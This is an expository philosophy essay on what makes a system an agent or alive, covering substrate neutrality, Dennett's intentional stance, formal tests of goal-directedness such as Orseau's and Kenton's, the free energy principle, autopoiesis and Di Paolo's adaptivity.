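An example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, shows why premise 2 is attractive. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. You can be nearly certain that she will dial another 1, because you know what she saw and what the emergency number is. If you had only a record of her nerve signals and muscle contractions, you could link one way of having learnt the number and one way of noticing the crash to one series of finger movements. Other callers would have done all three differently, and you could not tell from such records that they were all calling for help. Putnam makes a related claim about pain, that the functional state explains why the organism behaves as it does, whereas a mere correlate would not.

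In a 1999 paper, the philosopher Elliott Sober questions whether the more general explanation is the better one. He argues that scientists want depth as well as breadth, and that no objective rule ranks one above the other. A physiologist who traces the signals to the pedestrian's finger learns things the general explanation omits, such as why she fumbled the second digit.

Sober's point refutes the claim that material never explains anything. It is a weaker objection to premise 2, which is about what should go into a definition. A definition has to fit every member of a class, and the cause of one caller's fumble may be absent in the others. But if some physiological detail turned out to explain how all agents are able to act, premise 1 would require us to include it in the definition.

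Premises 2 and 3 are harder to defend for life. In *Learning from functionalism* (2010, first published in 1991), Sober asked what biologists could learn from the functionalists. A biologist may run a program to see how a model behaves when its equations are too hard to solve. Supporters of "strong" artificial life go further and claim that some programs could be alive. Sober challenged their arguments, and the philosopher Marc Lange took up the dispute in *Life, "Artificial Life," and Scientific Explanation*.

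One reason for doubt is that organisms spend much of their time processing matter. Many materials can carry a signal, so functionalism looks most plausible for jobs that consist of passing on signals. But to stay alive, a body also has to break down food, build tissue and get rid of waste. Its organization explains how these processes fit together, but each process also depends on how particular substances interact. An analogy with computer programs therefore can't show that other substances would work.

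It is uncertain how closely a synthetic system would have to match natural organisms to be alive. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist writing in the inaugural issue of the journal *Artificial Life*, sees no reason to doubt that a synthetic system could really be alive, though he doubts that a virtual one could. He leaves open whether a synthetic organism would have to resemble natural ones down to its molecules. If it would, premise 3 would be false of life, even if the definition named few materials or none.

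Lange raises a different difficulty by asking what the concept of life adds to biology beyond the signs of life, such as growth and reproduction. If biologists can explain each sign separately without needing to say that the thing is alive, then "alive" may not name a capacity that needs a single explanation. Premise 1 would then not help to define it.

Pylyshyn's pedestrian performs an action, so his example, unlike Putnam's hungry octopus, directly supports neutrality about agency. We explain which number she dials by what she sees and knows, without needing to mention neurons. The support is limited, though, because we take for granted that she cares about the people in the car. A theorist who thinks that only a mortal thing can have anything at stake will say that her body is part of the explanation of why she cares.

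### Systems that are partly alive

In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, the biologist Michael Levin argues against the very division between organisms and machines.

1. Engineers can combine living and manufactured parts in many proportions.
2. If everything is either a living thing or a machine, and nothing is both, then every such combination falls on one side.
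3. For many combinations, nothing about the system settles which side that is.
4. So a sharp division between living things and machines does not exist, and a theory of agency should not rest on one.

Levin's example for premise 3 is a cyborg with half human cells and half engineered circuitry. He adds that every embryo develops gradually from biochemistry into a purposeful mind, with no obvious point where one becomes the other. Simpler mixtures of living and engineered parts already exist. Baltieri and colleagues describe potted plants on robotic wheels that move to sunny spots, mobile robots that use insect antennae to detect pheromones, and rat neurons in a dish that learnt a navigation task after researchers connected them to a wheeled robot.

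But a distinction can be valid even if its border is vague. Levin's cyborg may be a borderline case of a living thing, but we can still tell that a dog is alive and a bulldozer isn't. A biochauvinist can also consider each part of a hybrid separately. She may say that in the rat-neuron robot, the neurons do the learning and the wheels only carry out the result.

Her reply works better for life than for agency. When the potted plant rolls into the sun, we can list which parts are alive and still not know whether the agent is the plant, the vehicle or the two together. This is a reason to separate the question of what is alive from the question of what is an agent. It doesn't show that an agent could do without living parts, since all three of the mixtures that Baltieri and colleagues describe contain some.

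Paul Schweizer says in *Artificial Brains and Hybrid Minds* that boundaries based purely on material structure are too narrow for functional or computational theories of mind. That is true if one accepts such a theory, which a biochauvinist has not done.

Levin wants to do more than abolish one boundary. He thinks that when we call something a machine or a mind, we are proposing a set of tools for dealing with it. We might rewire a clock, reset a thermostat's goal, train a dog and reason with a person, and we learn by trial which tools work. This view is neutral about material. Levin accepts that a thermostat can then have tiny goals, which leaves the view open to the charge of liberalism. The observers of the silicon sheet may also feel that he has changed the subject, because they wanted to know whether the sheet acts, and he tells them to find out whether it helps to treat it as if it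 did.

### Fairness between substrates

Levin also imagines an eloquent, personable alien visitor who is metallic and was perhaps made by other minds. He asks those who insist that living things are not machines whether they would judge its moral standing by its abilities, its composition or its origin. Many people would consider it prejudice to judge the visitor by its composition. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this reaction into a principle of substrate non-discrimination in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

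1. Two beings have the same functionality and the same conscious experience.
2. They differ only in the substrate that realizes these.
3. A difference in substrate has no moral importance in itself, any more than a difference in skin colour has.
4. So the two beings have the same moral status.

Premise 3 is plausible, and anyone who accepted the first two premises but denied the conclusion would have a lot to explain. But premise 1 assumes everything that the two sides of the debate about biology dispute. Biological naturalists can accept the principle and say it doesn't apply to a person and a computer, because they think the two differ in experience as well as substrate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves say that their principle does not imply that a digital computer could be conscious or match a human being's functionality.

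The comparison with racism cannot show that two beings are alike. A racist who admits that two people think and feel alike, but still ranks them by colour, violates the principle that like beings should be treated alike. A biologist who argues that silicon cannot support feeling does not violate that principle, though she may be wrong about the facts.

The principle is also about moral status, not about what makes something an agent. We can write a version for agency that leaves out experience: if two systems do the same things in the same way and differ only in material, then either both are agents or neither is. Hardly anyone would reject this, because it leaves open what "in the same way" covers. Suppose an amoeba and the silicon sheet both sense an obstacle, compare routes and correct their course. Someone who thinks action consists in sensing, comparing and correcting must call both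 agents or neither. But someone who thinks an agent must also be at risk of falling apart will want to know whether the sheet would fall apart if it stopped mending itself.

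## Agency as a pattern in behaviour

Some theories of agency are neutral about material because, according to them, agency depends only on what a system does. The scientists watching the silicon sheet already agree about how it behaves, so if one of these theories is right, they only need to work out whether the best way to predict the sheet's behaviour is to suppose that it has a goal.

### The intentional stance

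The best-known theory of this kind comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, you find out what the thing consists of and what is acting on it, and then apply the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, you assume that it has a certain design and will behave accordingly. You can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has brass wheels or silicon chips inside, although if somebody pumps it full of liquid helium you will need physics again. From the *intentional stance*, you predict it from its beliefs and desires:

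1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

Dennett's working rule for step 2 is to assume that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie from someone it had reason to trust. A chess computer, for example, has access to the position on the board and aims to win. If taking your knight would eventually lead to the loss of its rook, you predict that it won't take the knight. You could in principle get the same answer by tracing signals through its circuits, but in an earlier paper, *Intentional Systems*, Dennett called that "a pointless and herculean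 labor".

The strategy works on people almost all the time, and on most other mammals most of the time. Dennett thinks it works even on clams, since a clam that believes there is danger will keep its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed. It also works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough. He mentions an electrician who explained that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best.

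Dennett means this as more than advice about convenient ways of talking. He holds that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense, because there is nothing more to being a believer than that. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) contains a more cautious version, on which the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is good evidence that it really is an intentional agent. If a perfectly predictable system were opened up and nothing inside it resembled a belief, someone who treats predictability as evidence could change her mind about the system, while Dennett would have no reason to.

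### Whether the patterns are real

Many philosophers suspected that Dennett had made beliefs a matter of convenience, so that a thing would have them only while somebody found it useful to say so. Dennett (1991) replies in *Real Patterns* with six pictures, each a grid of 900 black and white dots. The same program printed each picture as a row of five black squares, adding more random noise to some than to others. The squares are obvious in the cleanest pictures and invisible in the noisiest one.

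You could send someone any of these pictures by listing its dots one at a time, which takes 900 bits. You could send a fairly clean picture in fewer bits by saying that each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, and then listing the exceptions. The list of exceptions grows with the noise, until in the worst picture it takes up as many bits as the rule saved. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody can come up with that description. The squares would therefore be real even to creatures with different eyes, who might never notice them.

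He thinks that beliefs and desires are real in this way. A note in the same paper says that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves in a chess game. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves in each position. Picking one of the 30 takes about 4.9 bits, while picking one of the three that a sensible opponent might choose takes about 1.6. Over 40 moves, assuming that the player wants to win saves about 130 bits, minus the bits needed to state the rules for finding sensible moves.

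In a passage from *True Believers*, reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines a Martian who charts the physical paths of everything on Earth but has no notion of belief or desire. An Earthling's predictions about people would amaze the Martian. Dennett says the patterns we describe as beliefs and intentions impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", because they persist through all sorts of physical variation. The Martian can follow each path and still miss what the different paths have in common.

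This answers the charge that the patterns exist only in the observer's mind, but it doesn't show that they are patterns of agency. Five black squares form a real pattern but don't do anything. There also isn't always one best description of what a system is doing. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), part of a programme to state Dennett's idea mathematically, treats the stance as optional and holds that there are in general many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. Dennett can accept this, since the same data may contain several real patterns, but then a question such as "What does the sheet want?" may have several good answers.

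His test is also easy to pass. The electrician's remark about lightning is shorter than a list of every place lightning has struck, so it describes a real pattern. Yet physics describes the strikes at least as well without saying that lightning wants anything. A stricter test would compare the intentional description with the best mechanical one.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) calculate whether a system is better described as a device or as an agent. Describing it as a *device* means stating directly how it responds to its inputs, while describing it as an *agent* means stating a goal that its behaviour serves. Anything can be described either way, so they compare how well each kind of description predicts what the system does.

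They start with examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. A thermostat is on the "knife edge" because the mechanical description, "if the temperature is too low, start heating", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the temperature near the setting". Part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, responds to each position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this part would consist mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, so it is much simpler to say that it wants to win.

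The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which tells an observer how to revise a probability after new evidence. Let *G* be the probability that the goal-seeking models, averaged together, give to the behaviour, and let *D* be the same figure for the mechanical models. If the observer starts by thinking an agent and a device equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a simulated triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the goal-seeking models, the triangle usually took a shortest route to one of the balloons, while in the mechanical models its next move depended only on its last move and what was in front of it. A triangle that ran in circles was classified as a device, and one that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, with odds of more than 900 to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue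 balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and the mechanical models predicted the route even less well. When the triangle moved at random, neither sort of model predicted its moves well, but the formula allows only two options and gave a 92 percent probability that it was a device.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A walker stands in the bottom left corner of a grid, facing east, and a target lies four squares to the east. The observer compares two models of how the walker moves. In the goal-seeking model, it makes the move that begins a shortest route to the target with probability 0.94, and each of the other three moves with probability 0.02. In the fixed-route model, it tries to go east with probability 0.94, wherever the target is, and makes each of the other three moves with probability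 0.02.

On the first run, the walker goes east four times and reaches the target. Both models give this a probability of 0.94⁴, or about 0.78, so the observer has learnt nothing about which is right. He then moves a barrier three squares long from elsewhere on the grid to a position between the start and the target. On the next run, the walker goes north once, east four times and south once.

| | Goal-seeking model | Fixed-route model | Probability of goal-seeking |
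|---|---|---|---|
| Before the runs | | | 50% |
| First run: four moves east | 0.94⁴ ≈ 0.78 | 0.94⁴ ≈ 0.78 | 50% |
| Second run: north, four moves east, south | 0.94⁶ ≈ 0.69 | 0.02² × 0.94⁴ ≈ 0.0003 | 99.95% |

Only the moves north and south change the odds. Each is 47 times as probable on the goal-seeking model as on the fixed-route model, so together they raise the odds in favour of the goal-seeking model from even to 2,209 to 1.

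Every number in the table is the probability of a move. The observer doesn't need to know whether the walker is a beetle, a clockwork toy or a patch of silicon compounds, and the table has no place to record it.

The 99.95 percent figure depends, however, on which rival models the observer considers. Suppose a walker always keeps a wall on its right. On the first run it would follow the bottom edge to the target. On the second it would turn north at the barrier, follow it east and turn south at the end, exactly as the actual walker did. If the observer adds this mechanical model, with the same rate of slips, it ties with the goal-seeking one. To separate them, he has to put the target in the middle of the grid, where a wall-follower would walk past it.

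Whether an observer judges a system to be an agent also depends on what the observer penalizes in a model. Anything that seeks a goal can be redescribed as a device that runs a program for finding the best move. If the observer penalizes only the length of the description, this redescription adds a fixed penalty, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider also penalizing models for the time they take to compute. They call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. An observer with unlimited computing power might hardly ever need to mention goals.

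### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that Orseau's test considers only what a system actually does. The test may wrongly classify as an agent a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

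Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares in a row, which can go left or right. The ice is slippery, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The causal graph has three points joined by two arrows:

choice → position → cheese

The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right, and 0.30 if it goes left. So a mouse that wants cheese will go right.

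An experimenter intervenes on the second arrow by moving the cheese so that it is on the left nine times out of ten. This swaps the probabilities. If the mouse then starts going left, its policy depends on where the cheese tends to be. The experimenter can also intervene on the first arrow by changing the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. With the cheese back on the right, a mouse that wants the cheese should again choose left. The mouse must be able to notice these changes, so the experimenter repeats each arrangement until the mouse has had time to learn.

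To find out whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes being on the right, the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position no longer affects what it gets. Kenton and colleagues have an algorithm that uses such experiments to label each point in a graph as a decision, a goal or neither, and they prove that its labels are correct under certain assumptions. One assumption is that agents always choose the best policy available to them. Another is that no two agents share a goal. When a human and a helpful robot want the same outcome, the algorithm treats them as a single agent.

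The thermostat has a weaker claim to agency here than on Dennett's account. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent on its own. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by trial and error, which would change their policy only with more training.

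This definition has an awkward consequence for animals. Suppose a species of moth flies towards the moon by a fixed reflex and never learns anything. If the moon started to harm moths, each moth would still fly towards it, though natural selection might change the reflex over many generations. By this definition, the moth alone is not an agent, but the moth together with its evolutionary history may be. Many people would rather say that the moth is an agent that acts badly.

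The algorithm's result also depends on how the experimenter draws the graph, as Kenton and colleagues admit. If he leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, adds that the algorithm finds an agent in one graph but not in another that represents essentially the same causal model. MacDermott's group instead measures how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimizes a given goal. This measure returns to Dennett's emphasis on prediction and makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. A mouse that wanders at random scores lowest, and one that always makes the uniquely best move scores highest.

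Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure is objective. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one that is just wandering. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's goal might be to eat this piece, to eat any cheese or to stop being hungry. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

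This ambiguity affects what the mouse wants much more than whether it wants anything. The experimenter can replace the cheese with olives or feed the mouse beforehand, and each experiment rules out some descriptions of the goal, though he may never narrow them down to one. Under every remaining description, the mouse still changes course when the food moves, unlike a stone.

### The free energy principle

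The neuroscientist Karl Friston first put forward the free energy principle as a theory of the brain and later extended it to things in general. It starts from a way of dividing a system from its surroundings. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that screens off what is inside from what is outside, so that once you know the state of the blanket, the inside tells you nothing more about the outside. In symbols,

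P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket).

Suppose a clerk in a basement copies down the reading of a rain gauge. You can learn about the rain from his log, but if you have already seen the gauge, you learn nothing more about the rain by reading the log. The gauge is a Markov blanket between the log and the rain. In a living thing, Friston's followers divide the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

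They then claim that if a system persists with such a blanket around it, we can describe its internal states as if they were inferring what is outside. *Variational free energy* measures how badly the inference is going. Let *q* be the guess about the surroundings that the internal state stands for. Then

free energy = (distance of *q* from the answer Bayes' rule would give) − ln P(signal).

The last term, including its minus sign, is larger when the signal is less probable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bacterium has a 50 percent chance of being near sugar, and its sensor fires 80 percent of the time when sugar is near and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. When the sensor fires, Bayes' rule gives an 80 percent chance of sugar. If the bacterium's internal state represents a guess of 50 percent, its free energy is about 0.92. If the state shifts to represent 80 percent,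 the free energy falls to about 0.69. The bacterium can also lower its free energy by swimming to places where it receives less surprising signals.

The description is neutral about material because it involves only variables and probabilities. It is also easy to satisfy. Baltieri and colleagues explain that a system can appear to minimize free energy at several scales at once and under different ways of dividing it up, so without further constraints everything might count as a system.

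Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected in 2022 that the principle rests on confusing a modelling tool with a boundary in nature. A Markov blanket is defined relative to the variables a modeller chooses, so a different choice may give a different blanket. In a row of dominoes, for example, once you know whether the fifth has fallen, knowing about the fourth doesn't help you predict the sixth. The fifth is therefore a blanket between them. The same is true of other dominoes in the row, but nobody thinks they are the boundaries of organisms. A cell membrane, by contrast, is a physical boundary that keeps some molecules in and others out, and we need chemistry to establish that.

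One response is to give up the claim about boundaries and keep the mathematics. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) treats Markov blankets as modelling tools that a theory of agency may use once it has other grounds for saying where the organism ends. This avoids the objection, but we can then no longer use the principle to identify agents.

A defender might instead insist that only blankets that last are boundaries. This would exclude the dominoes, which fall once and lie still, but it might not exclude pendulums, power grids and candles. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that all three may have steady states that we can describe with probabilities.

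Baltieri and colleagues think it a merit of the principle that it lets us see a society, a person and the person's cells as agents at the same time. This is attractive for cells and perhaps for societies, but without some further condition the same argument would also count candles as agents.

### Lookup tables and simple regulators

Candles and thermostats again raise the problem that Block called liberalism. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurrent behaviour, so if stability were enough for agency, all four would be agents. A theorist who relies on behaviour can reply that agency comes in degrees, or that we should look at what a system would do in other circumstances.

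Dennett's word "voluminously" suggests that agency comes in degrees. We can credit a thermostat with beliefs about only one thing and with only one desire. We can predict a person's answers to questions nobody has asked her, where she will be on Tuesday, and what she will do if it rains. On this view, granting the thermostat a tiny amount of agency is harmless. But not all the formal tests measure how much agency a system has. Orseau's 99.95 percent would mean that the observer is nearly certain that the walker is an agent, not that the walker is nearly as much of an agent as a person. A longer film of a very simple goal-seeker would raise the percentage, even though the goal-seeker would be just as simple.

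Considering how a system would behave in other circumstances excludes flames and hurricanes more firmly, because neither adjusts when its behaviour starts to have different effects. But the condition is easy to meet. An engineer could build a thermostat that reverses its own switch whenever the temperature drifts away from the setting. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, this thermostat would adapt and pass the test that an ordinary one fails. It still copes with only one change, whereas a mouse copes with many. The two replies therefore work better together, so that a system's degree of agency depends on how wide a range of changes it can adapt to.

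Lookup tables are harder to deal with. A small table that pairs each sight with a move will fail when the cheese moves, as the thermostat fails with the cooler. But a table like the one in Pelczar's Blockhead has an entry for every possible history, including those in which the cheese used to be on the right and has lately been on the left, and for those it lists the move "left". Such a table adapts in every experiment anyone could perform. It would also do well on Orseau's test, since a short statement of its goal would replace an astronomically long list.

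Someone who accepts Dennett's theory can agree that the table is an agent. This is easier to accept because nobody will ever build such a table for anything complicated. If a mouse could have only two different experiences at each step, the table would need more than a million entries for the twentieth step, and the number would double with every step after that. Any real system that adapts as widely as a mouse must therefore do it some other way, probably by keeping track of its surroundings and working out what to do. This is a good reason to judge agency by behaviour in practice, but it treats behaviour as evidence of something inside the system, and Dennett's theory was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary.

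*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that if we infer agency only from outward behaviour, behaviour becomes the mark of agency by default, and we can no longer ask whether a system merely mimics an agent. *Grokking the intentional stance*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, raises the same issue. One could require an intentional description to keep predicting a system in unfamiliar situations. To build one, you would want it to match the causes that produce the behaviour, and that requires assumptions about how the system works inside.

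A theorist who adds a condition about an agent's internal workings gives up the idea that only behaviour matters, but she can still be neutral about material. She might require that an agent keep some record of its surroundings and use it to choose between actions. A chip or a brain could do this, but Blockhead's spreadsheets do not do it in the ordinary way.

Even that wouldn't satisfy López-Díaz and Gershenson, whose complaint about the thermostat and the cell is partly that the two have norms with different origins. Somebody else chose the temperature that the thermostat maintains, and watching it switch on and off, for however long, would not show whether that matters.

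## Agency as self-maintaining organization

Some philosophers and biologists think a bacterium is an agent and a thermostat is not because of how their limits are set. A person sets the thermostat, but no one sets the range within which a bacterium keeps its internal salt levels. That range depends on what the bacterium needs to keep making its own parts, without which it would soon cease to exist. These accounts therefore consider what keeps a system in existence as well as what it does. They can still be neutral about material because they base agency on how a system is organized.

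### Organization and structure

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela distinguished a system's organization from its structure. Its *organization* is the set of relations between parts that makes it the kind of thing it is. Its *structure* is the actual parts and relations that make it up. Melting down a bicycle destroys its organization, but replacing its steel frame with an aluminium one changes only its structure. It is still a bicycle because the pedals still turn the wheel that moves the rider.

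A bacterium takes in sugar, builds new molecules and loses old ones, so its structure is always changing, but its organization stays the same until it dies. Maturana and Varela called this organization *autopoiesis*, or self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, including a boundary, and the components in turn keep the network going. In the bacterium, enzymes help to build the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and their ingredients close enough together to react. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own components.

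The definition mentions neither carbon nor proteins. But it does require a system to produce material parts, so it excludes a self-sustaining pattern of nerve signals. Varela therefore generalized it in 1979. His notion of *autonomy* keeps the circular dependence and drops the requirement that the processes be chemical or make physical components. Di Paolo states the circularity exactly in *Extended Life*. A network of processes is closed if it meets two conditions:

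1. Every process in the network depends on at least one other process in it.
2. Every process in the network helps to make at least one other process in it possible.

A closed network can still receive things from outside. A rotting leaf may supply the bacterium with sugar, but the rotting doesn't depend on the bacterium, so it is not part of the network. The network also warms the water around the bacterium, but this warming isn't part of the network because it doesn't sustain anything in it.

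Varela thought that the nervous system and the immune system were closed in this way. Di Paolo adds habits, which can sustain themselves because each performance strengthens the brain connections that lead to the next one. A smoking habit can sustain itself while it damages the smoker's lungs, so an autonomous system need not benefit the body that supports it. Di Paolo also requires the processes to be precarious, meaning that they would run down without the network they form.

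### Why self-production is not enough

Suppose that a bacterium dies when its energy store falls below 10 units. One bacterium has 80 units and is gaining more. Another has 12 and is losing one unit a minute, so it has about two minutes to live. Both are equally autopoietic, because autopoiesis is all or nothing. The definition gives us no grounds for saying that the second bacterium is worse off, or for expecting it to respond to the danger. Even a system that couldn't respond to danger would be autopoietic for as long as conditions happened to stay favorable.

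Varela wanted to be able to say that sugar is good for a swimming bacterium. To allow for better and worse, he spoke of major and minor breakdowns in autopoiesis. Di Paolo objects that autopoiesis is all-or-nothing, so it can't break down a little. He also doesn't want to make it a matter of degree, because differences in cognition would then be too easy to equate with differences in metabolism, and we could not explain why people care about things that have no direct effect on their metabolism.

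Di Paolo's solution, which he first published in 2005, was to leave autopoiesis as it was and add a second property. A system has *adaptivity* if, at least sometimes when it is near the limits of its survival,

1. it distinguishes changes that are taking it towards those limits from changes that are taking it away, and
2. it acts on the dangerous changes so that they slow down or reverse before it reaches the limits.

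Danger now comes in degrees, although death is still all or nothing. A bacterium with 12 units that is losing one a minute has two minutes left, while one that is losing a tenth of a unit a minute has twenty. Di Paolo measures how serious a breakdown is by how little time it leaves and how much the system has to do to compensate. For the system to be adaptive, something in it must respond to the decline. A vet may know that a sick dog has hours to live, but the vet's knowledge doesn't make the dog adaptive.

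Di Paolo calls a system an agent when its regulation extends to its dealings with its surroundings. A swimming bacterium seems to meet this condition. It alternates between straight runs and tumbles that leave it facing in a random direction. As it swims, it compares the amount of sugar around it with the amount a few seconds earlier, and if there is more, it delays the next tumble. It therefore spends longer swimming towards sugar than away from it. If it only slowed its metabolism when food was short, it would still be adaptive, but it would not be an agent in Di Paolo's sense because it would not be acting on anything outside itself.

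A bacterium can track sugar without tracking its own chances of survival. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that the gut bacterium *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. Its receptors respond to the shape of the molecule, regardless of what the molecule does for the cell. A defender of Di Paolo can call this a malfunction, since Di Paolo expects adaptivity to fail sometimes and accepts mechanisms that work only on average. But the obvious explanation for why the mechanism usually works is that bacteria with worse receptors left fewer descendants. Di Paolo objects to this kind of explanation because he thinks that if evolution merely weeds out organisms whose behaviour doesn't suit their needs, the connection between what an organism is and what it does is an accident.

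### The three conditions of 2009

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from what they hope is an uncontroversial description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They derive three conditions for agency from this description.

The first is *individuality*, which means that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a workplace only because somebody works there, and somebody else might have grouped them differently. If an agent also needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would be an agent who needed another observer, and so on without end. Living things avoid this regress by making their own boundaries. Dennett could reply that his theory avoids it too, since a real pattern needs no actual observer. But he would still have to accept that the same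 data may contain several overlapping patterns, whereas a bacterium's membrane gives it a single boundary.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the choice of boundary still matters, even under the 2009 definition. There is a good case that a bacterium has a natural boundary, but not that a hive of bees or a person with a pacemaker does. Whether the pacemaker belongs to the closed network depends on which processes we count and over what period, because the heart relies on it every second but the body will never build a new one.

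The second condition is *interactional asymmetry*: the agent must be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues reject two ways of making this precise. They reject defining the source as whatever supplies the energy, because the wind supplies most of the energy when a bird glides, yet gliding is still something the bird does. They also reject looking for statistical signs that changes in the agent come before changes in the environment, because a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it follow almost the same path, and gravity and air determine both paths except for a split second at the start.

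They conclude that an agent must sometimes change the conditions of its own interaction with the environment. If *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment and *p* is some of the conditions under which they affect each other, then, in simplified form:

- the change in *S* depends on *S* and *E*;
- the change in *E* depends on *S* and *E*;
- for a limited time, *S* brings about a change in *p*.

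The first two lines are symmetrical and would be true of any two things in contact. The third is true of the diver, whose leg muscles move the diver from contact with the rock into free fall, but not of the woman who slips.

The third condition is *normativity*. The system must regulate its interaction by a norm that it can fail to meet, as a bacterium can fail to find food. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The norm must also come from the system itself. A robot that drops a cup has failed only by its owner's standards, unless it has standards of its own. A bacterium's norm comes from its need to keep making itself.

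Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to several cases, including the bacterium and the tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease. The table also includes a candle flame.

| | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes: it makes its own parts and membrane | Yes: it drives and redirects its swimming | Yes: it regulates its swimming in a way that helps to keep it alive |
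| Candle flame | Doubtful: it keeps itself hot but doesn't make its wick | No: it never changes how it obtains wax or air | No: it needs air but regulates nothing to get it |
| Parkinson's tremor | Yes: the person's body maintains itself | Yes: the body supplies the movement | No: the movement serves no norm of the person's |

A candle flame helps to maintain the conditions it needs. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, and the hot air rising from it draws in fresh air from below. But when air becomes scarce, as it does if you lower a jar over the candle, the flame shrinks and goes out without changing how it draws in air.

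The tremor isn't an action, but the person is still an agent, and if she steadies her shaking hand with the other one, she acts. The tremor arguably fails the second condition as well, because Barandiaran and colleagues also say that an agent is not driven by a local mechanism working in isolation.

A change can also meet a system's norm without being the system's own action. When a cat pulls a cold kitten towards her, the result meets one of the kitten's norms, because the kitten needs to stay warm, but the cat is the one who acts.

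Barandiaran and colleagues think that the three conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, mainly because they find it hard to imagine a system that meets all three and isn't an agent. This is weak support, since people who think that agents need intentions can easily imagine one. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that none of the conditions refers to being alive. Neither does the final definition, on which an agent is an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself.

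### Closure of constraints

The claim that a flame doesn't make its wick relies on a distinction between the things a process uses up and the things that guide it. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio made this distinction precise in 2015. A *constraint* channels a process without being used up during that process. A river bank channels water, and an enzyme speeds up a reaction and can then do so again. Over a longer period the constraint wears out, so something has to replace it.

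A system has *closure of constraints* when its constraints maintain one another. The smallest version has two:

membrane → production of enzymes → enzymes

enzymes → production of membrane → membrane

In a simplified cell, the membrane holds the ingredients together, which allows the cell to make enzymes, and the enzymes allow it to make more membrane. The membrane and the enzymes depend on each other. A real bacterium has thousands of such dependencies, but the pattern is the same.

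For a candle, the corresponding diagram has only one line:

wick → burning of wax → heat and light

A candle's wick constrains the burning by drawing up melted wax, but the flame doesn't make the wick and slowly destroys it. Likewise, the metal strip in an old thermostat constrains the boiler, but a factory made the strip.

An enzyme may act in a thousandth of a second and last for hours, so we have to consider it both on the timescale at which it works and on the timescale at which the cell replaces it. López-Díaz and Gershenson draw on Montévil and Mossio to argue that a closed system must include both a slow process that depends on a faster one and a fast process that depends on a slower one. Otherwise the dependencies would form a chain, and the process at one end would depend on something outside the system.

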